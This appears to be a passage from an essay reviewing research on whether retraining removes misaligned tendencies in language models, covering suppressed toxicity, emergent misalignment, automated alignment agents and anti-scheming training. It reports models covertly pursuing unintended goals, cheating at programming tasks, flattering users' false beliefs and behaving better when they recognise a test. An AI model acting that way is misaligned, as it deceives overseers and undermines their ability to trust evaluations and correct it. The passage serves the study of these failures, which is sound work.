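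The weights hardly changed, including the ones that promoted toxic words. Many tiny changes throughout the model together kept those weights less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they could bring the toxic text back by reactivating the same weights. This is a fairly clear case of an old cause remaining while something else blocks its effect. But the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of training, and other kinds of retraining may not work this way.

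Internal measurements can also detect a tendency before it shows in conduct. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests. The feature was also more active in a model they had trained to cheat at programming tasks, which scored zero for misalignment on the same tests. A measurement like this might therefore distinguish a reformed model from one that still has a bad disposition but hasn't yet acted on it.

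Finding that the feature was inactive after retraining would be much less reassuring, because the tendency might have other causes that the researchers had not measured. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by holding selected features in place during the training that causes it. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with more training, even though the constraints still applied. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions an earlier method that penalised one internal direction representing a trait during training. That method failed for a related reason, because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

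*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also describes a stricter method that blocked the relevant directions completely. Misalignment did not return in a second pass, so the difficulty isn't necessarily permanent. However, all three methods were meant to prevent a tendency from forming, and they might not remove one that has already formed.

Another problem is that a change in the weights may have little to do with a change in conduct. Rao and colleagues looked for sudden turns in the direction of training, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They found one in the first round of risky advice but not in the later rounds, and the turns didn't consistently go with changes in the model's answers.

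Wang et al. and Vetter et al. both found that weakening a feature while a model runs can also improve its answers. This helps to show what causes the harmful answers, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so those answers would presumably return when the researchers stopped. A man whose temper was calm only while he took a drug would be in a similar position.

### Retraining for many situations

If training on a narrow set of good examples leaves gaps, one remedy is to test the model in many situations and keep the training methods that improve its behavior in all of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for such methods. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in smaller models, including agreeing with a user's false beliefs, disclosing private information and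 complying with disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, an agent proposed a way of retraining the model, trained it for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five public tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. Going from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%.

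For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further checks usually worked in longer conversations and on larger models too. When an agent aimed at only one test, the model didn't improve on others. This is some of the better evidence that retraining can change a fairly general tendency, and that the range of situations used in retraining matters.

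Chen and colleagues say that their precautions make it hard to improve on the unseen test without "a genuine behavioral change". That is probably true, but the watched thief's behaviour has also genuinely changed. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, when an outweighed tendency would be most likely to return. The unseen tests also measured only faults that researchers already knew how to describe. A model could do well on all of them and still respond badly to a prompt as unexpected as the one about roleplaying.

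They also tried the approach on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. In that experiment, they rejected any method that made the model better at identifying tests, because a model that recognizes tests could score higher without behaving better elsewhere.

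### When models recognise tests

A model can be said to recognise a test if signs of a test in the prompt affect what it does, whether or not it is conscious of anything. Its good conduct in tests is then weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere, just as a thief's leaving an open till alone is weaker evidence of reform if he realises that the owner left it open on purpose.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports joint work with OpenAI on covert actions, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Apollo Research tests AI models for this kind of behaviour. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a written set of rules against covert action before acting. According to OpenAI, the rate of covert actions in a range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3%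 for o4-mini.

That is a large improvement, but the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Adding such remarks to a model's reasoning or removing them changed the rate of covert actions, so at least some of the good conduct depended on signs that someone was testing the model.

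It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from models recognizing that they were being tested. They remarked on it in only about one case in twenty, so the remarks can't directly account for most of the improvement. But a model might respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. The training against covert action may not have been the main cause of the remarks. Their rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run meant to improve a model's abilities, which included no safety training.

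Developers can test a retrained model more carefully than a shop owner can test a thief by leaving the till open. The thief remembers the first open till when he comes to the next, and the owner can never see what the thief would have done if he hadn't suspected a test. Developers can run the same weights on the same task repeatedly, with and without signs of a test, and nothing carries over between runs unless they allow it. If the model behaves worse without the signs, its good conduct partly depended on them. If it behaves equally well, the developers have better evidence that retraining changed a general tendency, provided that they found all the signs.
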